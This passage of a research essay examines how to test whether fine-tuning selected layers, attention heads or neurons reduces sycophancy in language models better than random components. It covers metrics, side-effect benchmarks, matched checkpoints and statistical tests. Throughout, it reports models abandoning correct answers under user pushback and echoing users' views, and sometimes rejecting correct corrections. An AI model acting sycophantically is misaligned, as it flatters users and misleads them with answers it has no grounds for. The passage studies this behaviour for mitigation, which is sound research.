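| 20 | 9.04 | 9.84 | 9.77 | 10.33 | 8.1 |
| 24 | 7.91 | 8.36 | 7.92 | 9.07 | 5.4 |
| 28 | 6.97 | 7.30 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 4.5 |
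| 32 | 6.32 | 6.30 | 6.03 | 7.08 | −0.3 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 0 |

The 25% reduction at 12 layers, which Zuo and colleagues emphasize, looks like an outlier. The reductions at 8 and 16 layers are about half as large. At every other budget below 36, the random layers scored between the first *k* and the last *k* layers, but at 12 they did worse than both. The most likely explanation is that the random set happened to be a poor one. The paper doesn't say how many random sets were drawn, so a margin of around 13% is probably a better guess.

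The gap has to vanish at 36 layers, because every arm then trains the whole model. Overlap also shrinks the gap at smaller budgets, since 24 random layers will on average include two thirds of the selected ones. Dividing each reduction by the share of selected layers that a random draw misses gives a rough correction. The result is between 16% and 23% at six of the eight budgets below 36, with no clear downward trend. So the shrinking gap doesn't show that good layers matter less when the budget is large. Testing that would require excluding the selected layers from the random draw, which is possible only for budgets up to 18 layers, half of the model.

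Depth also explains part of the advantage. The first *k* layers practically tied with the selected ones at 4 and 24 layers, came close at 8, and beat them at 28 and 32. The selected layers clearly did better only at 12, 16 and 20. In a smaller model, the first three layers ranked among the top seven on all four datasets that Zuo and colleagues examined.

The choice of outcome measure can reverse the ranking of the arms. Training 12 selected layers gave more than twice the perplexity of training all 36, a much worse result. But Qwen2.5-1.5B scored higher on commonsense questions when eight selected layers were trained (59.1%) than when all 28 were (56.9%). The two results come from different models and training data, but perplexity also measures how well a model predicts every word of the examples, which a multiple-choice score does not.

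Another accuracy test, on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared layers selected on the training data with layers selected on data from a different task. When the model was trained on English instructions, accuracy was 75.2% with layers selected on those instructions and 73.5% with layers selected on coding examples. The paper lists 70.2% for random layers but doesn't name their training data. If they were trained on the same instructions, the layers selected on code achieved about two thirds of the improvement over random layers. The two selected sets shared roughly 65% of their layers, so the test is weak evidence that the selection is specific to the task.

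The selected set is partly random because it depends on which prompts are sampled for the ranking. When Zuo and colleagues repeated the ranking on this model with five different samples of 30 prompts, pairs of top-ten lists shared about eight layers on average. The selected arm should therefore include a few selections made with different prompt samples, as well as repeated training runs.

### Random layers against sycophancy

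No published study appears to have trained randomly chosen layers against sycophancy, so any prediction must rely on these related results. Pinpoint tuning is supervised, like the training in the perplexity experiment, but its truthfulness score is closer to the scheduling and math scores. A small margin on sycophancy and a larger one on side effects would fit these results best.

I consider that prediction tentative. The three experiments differ in model, ranking method, task and outcome, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one. Only Pang and colleagues compared a trained skill with retained abilities in the same runs, and only Zuo and colleagues varied the budget over a wide range.

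In Gemma-3, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* found the most accurate probes at layer 15 of the residual stream (99.6%) and around layer 10 of the MLP blocks (97.3%), which suggests that a layer-selection method for sycophancy would choose layers in this range. Accuracy was already high in the early layers, so a ranking by probe accuracy would depend on small differences. If a method picked layers 10 to 15 of the 34 in Gemma-3-4B, 18 of the 29 possible blocks of six neighboring layers would share no layer with the selected block. Training each of these 18 blocks separately would show how unusual the selected block is and how the result changes with depth.

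## Measuring sycophancy and side effects in every arm

Every arm needs the same tests, because scoring only the selected arm can't show what the selection contributed. The tests should measure how often the model drops correct answers and how often it refuses to admit real errors. They should also check whether the change carries over to situations that weren't in the training data, and what else the training changed.

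### What confidence and truthfulness miss

Chen and colleagues calculate confidence and truthfulness using only the questions that the tested model first answered correctly. Confidence is how often the model doesn't admit a mistake, and truthfulness is how often it keeps its answer. A second language model reads each conversation and decides whether the tested model admitted a mistake.

The confidence score doesn't show whether the model changed its answer. Before any training, Mistral-7B scored 4.69% on confidence and 63.58% on truthfulness, so it nearly always said it had made a mistake but kept its correct answer almost two thirds of the time. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. When Chen and colleagues added example dialogues to Qwen-14B's prompt, its truthfulness rose from 43% to 77% while its confidence fell from 11% to 7%. Truthfulness should be the main score because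 replacing a correct answer with a wrong one is worse than apologizing for a correct answer but keeping it.

Truthfulness is also hard to compare across arms, because each arm has its own set of correct first answers. An arm that has lost knowledge may get only the easy questions right, and those answers are also easier to defend. One remedy is to put the same first answers into the conversation for every arm, half right and half wrong, and then challenge them. This complements the ordinary test, in which the model defends its own answer.

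Truthfulness also measures only whether the answer changed. Yao and colleagues point out that such a rate depends on both how far a claim moves the model and how confident the model was in its original answer. Suppose a challenge lowers the log-odds of that answer by 2. If the model gave it a probability of 80%, the probability drops to 35%, and with two options the model switches. If the probability started at 95%, it drops to 72% and the model keeps its answer. Training could therefore raise truthfulness just by making the model more confident in all its answers. Recording the answer's log-odds before and after the challenge separates the two effects.

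### Refusing to admit real errors

Neither score includes questions the model first got wrong, so a model that never apologized or changed an answer would score 100% on both. The missing measure is the correction rate, the share of wrong first answers the model replaces with right ones after a challenge.

Chen and colleagues don't report this rate, but their other figures determine it. If *a* is the accuracy before the challenge, then

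accuracy after = *a* × truthfulness + (1 − *a*) × correction rate

Solving for the correction rate gives the last column below.

| Llama-2-13B Chat | Accuracy before (%) | Truthfulness (%) | Correction rate, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.96 | 18.89 | 41.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 34.27 | 84.06 | 5.0 |
| Top 16 heads | 48.77 | 69.00 | 21.0 |
| Top 32 heads | 48.18 | 76.77 | 16.2 |
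| Top 64 heads | 46.99 | 86.72 | 12.8 |
| 64 random heads, mean of five runs | 49.49 | 74.05 | 18.3 |

Every arm that abandoned fewer correct answers also corrected fewer wrong ones, even though the training dialogues included examples of admitting and fixing errors. Some of this loss may be harmless, because the original model changed its answers so readily that many of its corrections were probably luck. On four-option questions, a model that always switches to another option at random will correct a third of its errors. Reporting how often wrong answers change at all, as well as how often they become right, would help separate luck from real correction.

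The same trade-off appears without training. Lee steered Qwen3-4B toward keeping its answers, which cut the share of correct answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero. But the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy didn't improve.

Lee also gives a rule for when a challenge helps overall. If *k* is the share of correct answers abandoned and *c* is the correction rate, a challenge raises accuracy when

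*a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*)

For the top 64 heads, the right-hand side is 49%, just above the model's initial accuracy of 47%, and the challenge raised accuracy by half a point. The result depends on how hard the questions are, so an experimenter should report *c* and *k* separately for each arm.

The limit on reply length also affects the results. Lee's correction rate for Qwen3-4B was 43.2% with replies of up to 1,024 tokens, but only 12.3% with a limit of 96 tokens. The share of correct answers abandoned fell much less, from 13.6% to 8.4%. A short limit would therefore hide most of the self-correction that an arm had kept or lost.

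A bare challenge gives the model no new information, so an experimenter should also test whether it accepts a correction that is right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly, by having the user tentatively suggest the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on synthetic data against sycophancy accepted 27 to 47% of these corrections. Models without this training that were prompted to reason step by step accepted 61 to 75%. The paper doesn't report a rate for models with neither the training nor the prompt, so the exact loss from training is unknown.

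Recent models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopt an answer suggested by a user and one suggested by a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so part of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy is a general tendency to reject suggestions, including correct ones.

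Components selected for their role in sycophancy may also help a model respond to correct information, which matters when comparing them with random components. Shapira and colleagues ranked individual weights by their contribution to sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and set the top 1,000 to zero. Sycophancy fell, but so did the models' response to correct information from reliable sources. When they ranked weights for that response instead, 30 to 39% of the top 1,000 were also in the top 1,000 for sycophancy, compared with about 1% when they ranked weights for recalling facts. If attention heads behave similarly, training the selected heads could damage useful updating more than training random heads does. Researchers who measured only truthfulness would mistake that damage for success.

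Evaluations should also measure whether the model still agrees with true statements. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of each topic, such as a user who thinks the Earth is flat and one who thinks it is round. Steering against sycophancy reduced agreement with true statements by 20%. Testing only the false side would not have revealed this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all the false statements.

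### Wordings and kinds of sycophancy absent from training

The standard test of pinpoint tuning uses one of the ten challenge wordings that Chen and colleagues trained on. A high score could mean that the model has learned how to respond to those sentences.

They also tested Llama-2-13B on survey questions about language research, philosophy and politics, where a sycophantic model picks the answer that matches the user's stated views. Average agreement with the user fell from 83.5% to 81.3% after pinpoint tuning and to 80.7% after full fine-tuning. Both methods had raised truthfulness by more than 65 points on the challenge used for training. They didn't run this survey test with random heads, so we don't know whether the small transfer depends on which heads are tuned.

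Even a change in wording may remove much of the benefit. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* reruns pinpoint tuning on a Llama-2 model and reports 30.7% accuracy under the usual challenge, up from 12.4% without training. When the user instead said "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", accuracy was 15.3%. When the misleading claim came with the question, accuracy was 9.3%, against 6.8% for the untrained model. The paper has no untrained score for the new wording, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit remained.

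Shapira and colleagues offer a good model for a transfer test, because they ran the same tests on the selected weights and on a control set of random weights from the same matrices, with similar magnitudes. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the user.

| Llama-3.1-8B, answers changed (%) | Original | Selected weights removed | Random weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordings used for the selection, new questions | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 |
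| Close paraphrases | 57.6 | 40.3 | 57.5 |
| Pushback after the answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 84.7 |
| User gives an argument | 89.7 | 55.4 | 89.3 |
| Pushback, dataset not used for the selection | 83.0 | 50.6 | 82.8 |

Here the random control had practically no effect. That doesn't predict how random heads would perform after training, since removing a few unimportant weights doesn't teach the model anything new.

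The effect didn't extend reliably to other kinds of sycophancy. Excessively positive feedback on users' work hardly changed in Llama (49.4% to 49.9%) and rose in Qwen (42.2% to 47.9%). Suppressing one kind may encourage another. *Beacon* (2025) found that prompts against a model's main type of sycophancy often left it in place or brought out a different one. That study used prompts, so its results are only a reason to check for the same effect after training.

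A reasonable minimum for a random-head experiment is to test each arm on new questions with the challenge used in training, on several unseen wordings of that challenge, and on at least one other kind of sycophancy. The selected and random arms may score the same on the first test but differ on the others.

### General benchmarks and KL divergence

General benchmarks show whether training damaged particular abilities. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) tested nine areas in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*: code, following instructions, factuality, general knowledge, common sense, resolving pronouns, math, resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful requests. The last two are relevant to sycophancy experiments, though easy to overlook, because training a model to stand firm could plausibly change when it refuses.

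KL divergence can detect changes that no benchmark covers. At each position in a text, it compares the trained model's probabilities *p* for the next token with the original model's probabilities *q*:

KL = sum over all tokens of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

Chen and colleagues averaged the KL divergence over 1,000 web texts of up to 128 tokens each. For scale, if the original model splits its probability 50–50 between two words and the tuned model splits it 54–46, the KL divergence is about 0.003, close to the value for pinpoint tuning on Llama-2-13B. A 65–35 split gives about 0.046, close to the value for full fine-tuning.

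KL divergence doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, and an average over web text can miss a large change in conversations. After pinpoint tuning, Mistral-7B and Qwen-72B had the same KL divergence from their original models, 0.0008. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Mistral gained 6.7 points and Qwen lost 3.7. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these changes of 11 and 6 problems could partly be noise. It would be useful to also measure KL divergence on ordinary conversations in which the user doesn't challenge the model's answers.

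Accuracy before the challenge belongs among the side effects too.

### Comparing side effects at equal sycophancy reduction

An arm that learned less will usually have fewer side effects, and one trained with a learning rate of zero would have none. If training random heads reduces sycophancy less than training selected heads but preserves math better, the random heads may not be safer to train, because training the selected heads might have preserved math just as well if it had stopped earlier.

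Side effects should be compared at checkpoints where the arms have reached the same level of sycophancy. Suppose the selected arm ends with 86% truthfulness and has lost 2.0 points on GSM8K, while the random arm ends with 74% and has lost 1.2. If the selected arm had lost only 0.7 points when it passed 74%, it had the smaller side effect at that level, even though its final loss was larger.

The experimenter saves checkpoints at regular intervals in every run and measures their truthfulness on validation questions. For each of several truthfulness levels, such as 65%, 70% and 75%, the experimenter runs the side-effect tests on each run's closest checkpoint. Each random draw needs its own matched checkpoint, because averaging the draws first would mix models that learned a lot with models that learned little. If an arm never reaches a level, it can't be compared at that level.

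The comparison of matched checkpoints also needs to include correction rates, because two arms can both keep 75% of their correct answers while one fixes far more of its errors.

Comparing side effects between arms requires checkpoints from more than one learning rate. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and found two settings whose scores on the new task differed by only 1.03 points. The setting with the lower learning rate and smaller batches retained 9.27 points more on the earlier abilities. An unlucky choice of settings could therefore create a large difference in side effects between two equally good sets of heads.

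Liu and colleagues dealt with this by collecting the checkpoints from all their learning rates and plotting forgetting against learning. For each method, they kept the frontier, the checkpoints that no other checkpoint of that method beats on both measures. Their finding that full fine-tuning can forget less than LoRA depended on this step, because LoRA seemed to forget less when they used only the learning rate that was best for learning. Early checkpoints can still differ from completed short runs because the learning rate hasn't yet fallen to zero, so it is worth confirming an important result with a few such runs.

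The pinpoint-tuning results allow a rough version of this comparison, using the number of tuned heads in place of checkpoints. Tuning 64 random heads gave 74% truthfulness, which falls between the results for the top 16 and top 32 heads. Interpolating between those two results gives the selected heads a correction rate of 17.9% and an accuracy before the challenge of 48.4% at the same truthfulness, compared with 18.3% and 49.5% for the random heads. The random heads therefore did at least as well on both measures at equal truthfulness, although they needed more parameters. This is only suggestive, because the selected-head figures are interpolated from two runs and the paper reports no benchmark scores or KL divergence for the random heads.

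### A Few Bad Neurons

*A Few Bad Neurons*, published in January 2026 by O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, shows how much results depend on the choice of measures and arms. They tried to reduce sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by training about 3% of the MLP neurons in chosen layers.

To find the neurons, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They trained a linear probe on these features to recognize sycophantic replies, then mapped the probe's weights back to the model's neurons. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the vector that an MLP block reads and writes. They made the 20% of neurons with the largest weights trainable.

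The training loss had three parts:

loss = prediction error + α × KL divergence from the original model + β × entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are, and α and β set the strength of the added terms. The KL term directly penalizes changes to the model's outputs, so it should limit side effects no matter which neurons are trained.

The main tests were the same three sets of survey questions that Chen and colleagues used. The table shows how often each model chose the answer matching the user's view.

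| Agreement with the user (%) | 2B, language research | 2B, philosophy | 2B, politics | 9B, language research | 9B, philosophy | 9B, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91.3 | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 74.2 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic data | 49.3 | 79.7 | 49.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 74.6 |
| Pinpoint tuning, 48 heads | 89.8 | 90.4 | 50.1 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 74.0 |
| Neurons chosen from raw activations | 50.3 | 54.0 | 86.4 | 79.9 | 69.6 | 92.2 |
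| Neurons chosen from sparse features | 50.0 | 50.2 | 79.6 | 83.4 | 60.8 | 86.1 |

With the sparse-feature neurons, the 2B model's agreement fell from 91% to 50% on language research but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. The paper's tables show more agreement on politics in both models, although its text lists politics among the improvements.

A score of 50% is also hard to interpret when there are two answer choices, because a model would score about 50% whether it ignored the user, guessed, or always picked the same letter. Asking each question twice, with the user taking opposite sides, would distinguish these cases.

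The other tests are inconclusive. On a set of 53 open-ended questions, the 2B model chose the sycophantic reply as often as before, and the 9B model chose it in 12 of 27 cases, up from nine. On Syco-Bench's four tests, the 2B model improved on one and the 9B model on three.

No arm trained randomly chosen neurons. The closest comparison is the arm whose neurons were chosen using a probe on raw activations, which used the same layers, data and training method. Its results follow the same pattern as those of the sparse-feature arm, including the rise on politics. The paper reports that the two probes gave very different top weights, so the data and loss may account for most of the effect. On the 2B model, the sparse-feature neurons did better by about four points on philosophy and seven on politics, but without a spread across runs, we can't tell whether these gaps exceed normal variation.

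The two arms may also have trained different numbers of neurons. The raw probe's weights had no outliers, so it would take more of them to make up 20% of the total. If the weights were normally distributed, it would take about 7% of the neurons.

Pinpoint tuning is an even less suitable control because it used different training dialogues and tuned attention heads instead of neurons. The experiment shows that the whole procedure changed the models a lot, but it can't show that choosing these neurons mattered. It also can't show that the procedure preserved general abilities, since the paper reports no general benchmarks or KL divergence after training.

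A random-neuron control would need the same number of neurons in each layer, the same data and all three parts of the loss. Running both arms without the KL term would show whether any protection came from the neuron selection or the KL penalty.

### Separate data for selecting and scoring

If the questions used to rank components also appear in the test, the selected arm gets an advantage that no random arm can have. Its heads might suit those questions but work no better than random heads on new ones.

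*A Few Bad Neurons* trained its probe on about 1,200 of its 20,000 generated prompts and tested sycophancy on other datasets, so its scoring avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues built their path-patching prompts on the template of the benchmark they later used for scoring, and they don't say whether the two sets shared questions. They also don't describe a separate validation set for choosing the number of heads.

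| Set of questions | What it is for | Arms that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | scoring the heads, layers or neurons | selected |
| Training | fine-tuning | all trained arms |
| Validation | choosing learning rates, the number of heads and matched checkpoints | all trained arms |
| Test | final scores for sycophancy and side effects | all |

The split should be by question, so that all wordings of a question stay in the same set. The transfer tests also need wordings that appear in none of the first three sets.

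The bias from reusing data can be small. Lee found that choosing a probe's best layer on the test data raised its score by about 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Joshi and colleagues reached the same conclusions whether or not they kept validation and test questions apart, but both of their methods could benefit equally from the reuse. When the test includes questions used to rank components, only the selected arm benefits, and even a small bias can matter if that arm leads the random components by only a few points.

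## How large a margin shows that the selection mattered

Whether a margin is large depends on how much random sets differ. A 12-point lead is large if random sets all score within two points of each other, but not if their scores span 30 points. Chen and colleagues repeated their random arm five times on Llama-2-13B and reported a standard deviation (SD) for each score, so their margins can be tested.

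| Llama-2-13B Chat | Untrained | 64 random heads, mean ± SD | Top 64 heads | Margin | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (%) | 0.08 | 60.11 ± 7.37 | 71.92 | 11.81 | 84% |
| Truthfulness (%) | 18.89 | 74.05 ± 4.73 | 86.72 | 12.67 | 81% |
| Accuracy before the challenge (%) | 48.96 | 49.49 ± 0.36 | 46.99 | −2.50 | – |
| Accuracy after the challenge (%) | 30.34 | 45.90 ± 1.44 | 47.55 | 1.65 | 90% |

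The last column gives the random arm's improvement as a share of the selected arm's. Random heads produced about four fifths of the selected heads' improvement in both sycophancy scores.

The share of the gain that random heads recovered looks high partly because the model scored so low before tuning. Pinpoint tuning raised Mistral-7B's truthfulness by only 21 points, from 63.58% to 84.69%. If random heads had trailed by the same 12.67 points there, they would have recovered 40% of the gain. A paper should report both the margin and the share of the gain recovered, because either alone can mislead.

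Chen and colleagues describe the random arm as 64 randomly chosen heads with "five times repetition". This most naturally means five different sets of heads, each trained once, and the calculations below assume it does. If they instead trained one set five times, the SD does not measure how much results differ between random sets.

The paper doesn't list the five scores, but the SD limits how far apart they can be. Among *m* values, none can lie more than (*m* − 1)/√*m* SDs from the mean, which is 1.79 SDs for five values. Every random run must therefore have scored between 65.6% and 82.5% on truthfulness, which is worse than the selected heads but more than 46 points better than the untrained model. For confidence, the possible range is 46.9% to 73.3%, so one random set may have done better than the selected heads.

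### Better than the average random set

"The selected heads beat random heads" can mean that they beat the average random set or nearly every random set. Beating the average is much easier, and the two claims need different tests.

To test the selected heads against the average, divide the margin by the uncertainty of that average, where *s* is the SD across random sets and *m* is the number of sets:

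*t* = margin / (*s*/√*m*)

For truthfulness, *s*/√*m* is 4.73/√5 = 2.12, so *t* = 12.67/2.12 = 6.0. For confidence, *t* is 3.6. Five draws give four degrees of freedom, so the one-sided p-values are 0.002 and 0.012. Each is the probability of a margin at least this large if the selected heads were no better than the average random set.

This calculation treats the selected heads' score as exact, but Chen and colleagues give only a single score for them, with no variation across training seeds. A second run on the same heads would have scored somewhat differently. If the selected arm has *r* runs, the uncertainty of the margin becomes

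√(*s*²/*m* + seed variance/*r*)

With one selected run, the truthfulness margin would lose significance at the 5% level only if the seed SD were above roughly 5.5 points. That is unlikely, because the random runs had an SD of 4.73 points even though they varied in both heads and seeds. The confidence margin is less secure, because it would lose significance at a seed SD of about 4.5 points, which is consistent with the random runs' SD of 7.37 on that measure.

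So the selected heads very probably beat the average random set on truthfulness, and probably did on confidence.

### Better than nearly any random set

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem when they compare one patient with a few healthy people. They don't want to know whether the patient scores below the healthy average, since half of all healthy people do. They want to know whether the score would be unusual for a healthy person. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, describe the standard test, which carries over directly if the selected heads are the patient and the random sets are the controls:

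*t* = margin / (*s* × √(1 + 1/*m*))

The divisor now includes the full spread among individual random sets, plus a small amount because five draws only estimate the average. It hardly shrinks as *m* grows, because more draws improve the estimate of the average but don't reduce the spread among the sets.

| | Confidence | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Against the average random set: *t* | 3.6 | 6.0 |
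| One-sided p | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Against an individual random set: *t* | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| One-sided p | 0.11 | 0.035 |

As Rittmo and McIntosh explain, the p-value of this test also estimates the share of the control population that would score more extremely than the case. By this estimate, about 3.5% of random sets would match the selected heads on truthfulness, and about 11% would match them on confidence. These estimates are very rough because they come from only five draws. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.5% figure runs from practically zero to about 25%.

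The test assumes that the scores of random sets follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with five values. It also assumes that the draws are independent and that both arms had equally good training settings, which is uncertain here. The p-value also depends on how the researchers calculated the SD. Some software divides by *m* instead of *m* − 1 by default, which makes the SD of five values about 11% too small. If the researchers used that default, correcting it would raise the truthfulness p-value from 0.035 to 0.047.

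Kadir and Sonntag's experiments on steering a vision-language model show that a selected set of heads can clearly beat the average of random sets without beating every random set. One of their selected sets had a steering score of 0.173. Twenty layer-matched random sets averaged −0.086, with a 95% interval for the average of −0.176 to 0.003. The selected set was about six standard errors above the average, yet two of the 20 random sets steered at least as well. The random sets varied so much that beating their average was weak evidence that the selection mattered.

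### The rank test

A simpler test needs no normal distribution. Suppose the selected set is really no better than a random draw. Then it and the *m* random sets are interchangeable, and each has the same 1/(*m* + 1) chance of coming first. More generally, if *b* random sets do at least as well as the selected one,

p = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

Five random draws can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the margin is. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 draws, all of them worse than the selected set, and reaching 0.01 takes 99.

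The plain share of random sets that did as well, *b*/*m*, is the wrong p-value to use, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. When no random set does as well, *b*/*m* is exactly zero, which no finite number of draws can justify. With 20 draws and a 5% threshold, it produces false alarms 9.5% of the time (2/21), because the selected set passes if it ranks first or second out of 21.

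In the 2024 experiment, the selected heads beat all five random sets on truthfulness, so the rank test gives a p-value of 0.17. For confidence, it gives 0.17 or 0.33, depending on whether one random set beat the selected heads. The *t* test gives 0.035 for truthfulness from the same data only because it assumes a normal distribution and uses the size of the lead. If the distribution of random-set scores has a long upper tail, the rank test is more reliable.

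Testing several measures or several selections raises the number of random draws needed. Kadir and Sonntag tested twelve sets of heads and corrected for all twelve. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value was 0.048, or 0.57 after multiplying by twelve, so no set could have passed. They therefore used 250 draws for the two most promising sets, which lowered the smallest possible p-value to 0.004, or 0.048 after the correction. A study that tests sycophancy on two measures and counts success on either one needs 39 draws instead of 19.

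The rank test also requires treating the selected and random sets equally. If each random set gets one training run, the selected set should also be represented by one run, chosen in advance, rather than the best of several. Averaging several runs of the selected set is acceptable, since it only makes the test slightly conservative.

### Draws, seeds and test questions

A random arm's score varies with the choice of heads, the training seed and the choice of test questions. Many papers measure the variation from only one of these, and it is often the wrong one for judging whether the selection mattered.

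The uncertainty due to test questions is the easiest to calculate and usually the smallest. Before training, Llama-2-13B answered 2,393 questions correctly and then abandoned 1,941 of those answers. With roughly that many questions, a truthfulness score has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points. The score could easily change by five points in either direction with a different random set. A researcher who trained one random set and used only the test-question error would therefore be overconfident, calculating that a 12.67-point margin was 11 standard errors from zero.

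In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model's error rate with the original training seed fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, and the interval for one of the size increases excluded zero. Retraining with three new seeds gave average error rates between 0.0397 and 0.0407 at all four training-set sizes, so the trend had come from the original seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar.

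Repeating the training with new seeds can't replace drawing new heads, though. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the researchers removed one part of a model's activations during fine-tuning and, as a control, removed a random part of the same size. They acknowledge that they drew the random part only once and trained with it under three seeds. Their interval for the control's effect, −7.0% to 7.6%, therefore doesn't reflect how much the effect varies from one random part to another.

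To separate the two sources, treat each score as an average plus an effect of the draw and an effect of the seed. If every random set gets one run, then

*s*² = draw variance + seed variance

Chen and colleagues' figures give only the total variance from seeds and draws of heads, which is 4.73² = 22.4 for truthfulness. If repeated runs on the selected heads had an SD of two points, the seed variance would be 4, leaving 18.4 for the draws, an SD of 4.3. If the seed SD were four points, the draws would account for an SD of only 2.5.

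This shortcut assumes that selected and random heads are equally sensitive to the seed. Training some random sets twice, with different seeds, gives a direct estimate of the seed variance, which is half the average squared difference between the two runs. If five sets have differences of 2, 3, 1, 4 and 2 points, the average square is 6.8, so the seed variance is 3.4 and the seed SD is 1.8 points. The draw variance is the variance of the five sets' averages minus half the seed variance, because averaging two runs leaves half the seed variance in each average.

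With *D* draws and *S* runs per draw, the random arm's average has

variance = draw variance/*D* + seed variance/(*D* × *S*)

The table applies this to 20 training runs, with the SDs of 4.3 and two points from above.

| Use of 20 runs | Standard error of the random average (points) |
|---|---|
| 20 draws, one run each | 1.1 |
| 10 draws, two runs each | 1.4 |
| 5 draws, four runs each | 2.0 |
| 1 draw, 20 runs | 4.3 |

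Twenty runs on a single random set are barely more informative than one. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, derive the general rule. Runs that share an arbitrary choice are correlated, so if *ρ* is their correlation and *σ*² the variance of a single run, the average of *k* runs has a variance of

*σ*²/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × *ρ* × *σ*²

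The second term doesn't shrink as *k* grows. In the example, runs on the same random set have a correlation of 0.82 because differences between draws account for 82% of the total variance.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many arbitrary choices as possible. In their five test cases, which used smaller models, the choice of data caused the most variance, and initial weights and the order of the training examples each caused less than half as much. Pinpoint tuning starts from existing weights, so a new seed mainly changes the order of the dialogues. Experimenters could also give each run its own sample of dialogues, since Chen and colleagues had a pool of 80,000 and used fewer than 8,000 per run.

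The dialogues can vary without making the comparison unfair if each selected run shares its dialogues and their order with one random run. The pairs then show how often the selected heads win. If each arm is equally likely to win a pair, the selected heads win all five pairs with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. This p-value is lower than the rank test can give with five draws, but it supports only the weaker claim that the selected heads beat a random set more than half the time.

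### How many runs to plan

The number of runs depends on the smallest margin that the experiment should be able to detect. For the claim about the average random set, a common target is an 80% chance of detecting a true margin at a one-sided 5% level. This requires

√(*s*²/*m* + seed variance/*r*) ≤ smallest margin / 2.49

where 2.49 is the sum of 1.645 (for the 5% level) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). The total number of runs is lowest when *m*/*r* equals *s* divided by the seed SD. With an *s* of 4.73 and a seed SD of two, that means about 2.4 random runs for every selected run.

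| True margin to detect (points) | Random draws, one run each | Runs on the selected heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 21 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of draws required. The formula treats the SDs as known, so adding two or three draws is wise when it gives fewer than ten. Confidence requires more draws than truthfulness because its SD is larger.

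Drawing more random sets does less to support the claim that the selected set beats nearly any random set. Rittmo and McIntosh give the example of comparing healthy controls with a patient whose true score is two SDs below the healthy average. With 16 controls, the test detects the deficit 58% of the time. Adding more controls never raises that above 64%, because the patient's own measured score also varies. *Assessment of visually guided reaching in prodromal Alzheimer's disease*, a study protocol, chose 24 controls because that number brought the chance of detection close to its maximum.

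Very small control groups, however, make the test much less able to detect real effects. Rezwan, Docherty and colleagues (2015), in *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data*, applied the same *t* test to DNA from individual patients with known abnormalities. In one group of patients, five controls revealed none of the main disease sites. Ten controls revealed most of the known regions, 20 revealed all of them, and using 50 added little. Their criteria were stricter than a single test at the 5% level, so these numbers don't transfer exactly, but between ten and 20 draws seems reasonable.

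The selected heads can be retrained repeatedly until their average score is precise. If that average is two SDs above the random average, there is a 65% chance that none of 19 random sets will match it, as the rank test requires. With 39 random sets, the test allows one to match it, and the chance of passing rises to 78%.

This many runs is practical for a model of this size. At the published training speed, one pinpoint-tuning run takes about 13 minutes, so training 19 random sets would take a little over four hours on the same hardware. Testing each model and searching for a learning rate take extra time, but training time is not a good reason to stop at one random set.

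Many researchers still compare their selection with a single random draw. *DV-Lens* (2026), which edits selected columns of a model's weight matrices, reports a success rate of 30.82% for its edits and 3.13% for random ones of the same size. It used one random draw for each combination of settings, and it notes that the difference of 27.69 points doesn't measure uncertainty across repeated draws. A gap that wide, averaged over thousands of combinations, would probably remain with more draws, but smaller gaps may not. Kadir and Sonntag's layer-matched random sets had steering scores from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparison with only one of them could have made almost any selected set look excellent or useless.

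### Converting the margin into heads

A margin in truthfulness points is hard to weigh against the effort of running path patching. It can help to estimate how many selected heads would do as well as 64 random ones. Chen and colleagues trained the top K heads for five values of K, so a rough estimate is possible.

| Heads trained | Confidence (%) | Truthfulness (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
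|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | 23.84 | 37.51 | 48.49 | 36.52 |
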